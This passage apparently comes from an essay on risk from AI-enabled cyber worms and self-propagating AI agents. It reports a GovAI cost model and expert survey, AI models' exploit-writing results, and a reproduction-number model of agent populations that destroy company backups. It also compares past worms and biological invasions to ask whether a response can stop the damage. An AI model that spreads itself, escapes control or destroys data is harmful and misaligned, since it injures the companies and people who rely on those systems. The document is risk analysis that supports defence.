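They then compare a world without further AI progress to one in which a study finds that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit gives an attacker administrator privileges or higher on a machine, needs no action by the user, and works on more than 10 million systems. They assume that the AI model has no safeguards and anyone can download it.

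As a rough example, suppose 25% of these hackers can develop the exploit, 10% of those can build the rest of the worm, and there is an 85% chance that someone in the class is willing to release it. The chance of an attack is then about 2% a year. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the expected damage is about $1 billion a year.

That calculation could greatly understate the risk, because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. The survey responses suggest 10,000 to 100,000 hackers are at this level. If they differ in ability, the same percentages would mean that 250 to 2,500 of them could build the worm, and only one has to release it. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the model should probably have included the number of attackers separately.

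#### What the survey found

The model's estimates suggest that this advance in AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave of the survey had 21 respondents and the second had 17, of whom only four were experts.

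The median expert thought the advance would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 by a factor of 3.5, to 41%. The median superforecaster thought it would triple the chance, to 15%. The median expert's estimate of the expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

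Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausibly high because the record from 2009 to 2025 suggests about $1 billion a year. The relative increase is probably more informative than the totals, though it also comes from a small group they recruited partly for convenience.

Respondents disagreed most about who would launch an attack. The table gives estimates of the chance that, in a given year, at least one attacker in each class would be willing to launch one if able.

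| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti gave teams a low figure because criminals who want money have good reason to avoid attention, and no such group is known to have released a worm expecting it to do widespread damage. But the teams also include terrorist groups, which might care less about being caught.

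Respondents also disagreed about how much safeguards would help. The median respondent in both groups thought keeping the model private, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, but some respondents expected the effect to be small.

The survey ended in January 2026, before AI models became much better at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, did so 181 times. According to the GovAI report, the median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative.

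### What this means for AI agents

The GovAI estimates cover ordinary worms that people write with AI, which spread using exploits prepared before release. They don't cover worms like the one Guan and colleagues built, which are steered by AI agents that work out an attack for each target, so they don't show how much damage a population of AI agents would do.

Even a population of agents that is dying out could do a lot. With a reproduction number of *R* below one, *N* agents and all their descendants add up to an average of

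total = N / (1 − R)

If *R* is 0.8, a population that starts with 1,000 agents will total 5,000, including the first 1,000, before it dies out. Suppose one in a hundred destroys a company's records and backups, costing the company $10 million. The total damage is $500 million. Raising *R* to 0.9 doubles the damage, although the population still dies out.

Estimating dominance requires evidence about growth, losses, carrying capacity and who depends on the agents. To estimate harm, researchers need to know what a single agent can reach, whether victims can undo the damage, and how many other people rely on those victims. They could give an agent access to a copy of a company's network and test whether it can destroy the backups before a security team notices. If it couldn't, researchers would still know little about dominance, because people could come to depend on AI systems that had never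 damaged anything.

### Does severe harm bring a response that ends it?

A system that does obvious damage gives people a reason to stop it. Sometimes the prospect of a response is enough to deter its creators from using it. Halstead and Righetti cite a report that the creators of the Conficker worm considered it too risky to use because it had attracted so much attention.

WannaCry fits this idea best. Its ransom demands made the attack obvious, and a researcher stopped most of the damage the same day. But he could stop it only because of a feature of the worm's own code. At WannaCry's rate of growth, four more hours would have led to about ten times as many infections.

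The response to NotPetya came too late to prevent most of the damage. Maersk nearly lost all its data, and one crucial backup survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline. NotPetya's design limited it more than defenders did, since it spread mainly within networks and disabled the computers it infected. The worm also harmed Russia itself, which Halstead and Righetti suggest partly explains why Russia hasn't released another like it.

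Amphibian declines caused by the chytrid fungus peaked in the 1980s, before scientists identified the fungus in 1998. In 2019 Scheele and colleagues wrote that no method had yet proved effective at controlling the disease in the wild. Of the 292 surviving species with known population trends, 60 showed early signs of recovery, although the fungus was still present.

People noticed chestnut blight much sooner. In 1911 Pennsylvania began cutting down infected trees to contain it, but the campaign failed within a few years. *Regional Variability of Chestnut (Castanea sativa) Tolerance Toward Blight Disease* credits more tolerant trees and a virus that weakens the fungus with preventing the worst in Europe. The fungus persists there, so the virus reduced the harm without ending the invasion. That protection may not be permanent everywhere, since the same study found no weakened strains at Buje,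 in Croatia, where earlier researchers had found them.

A quick response would therefore limit some kinds of harm from AI agents more than others. If agents stole small sums from many people, investigators might take years to connect the thefts, but they could still prevent later ones. If an agent destroyed the only copies of a hospital's records in an hour, finding the agent the next day wouldn't restore the records.
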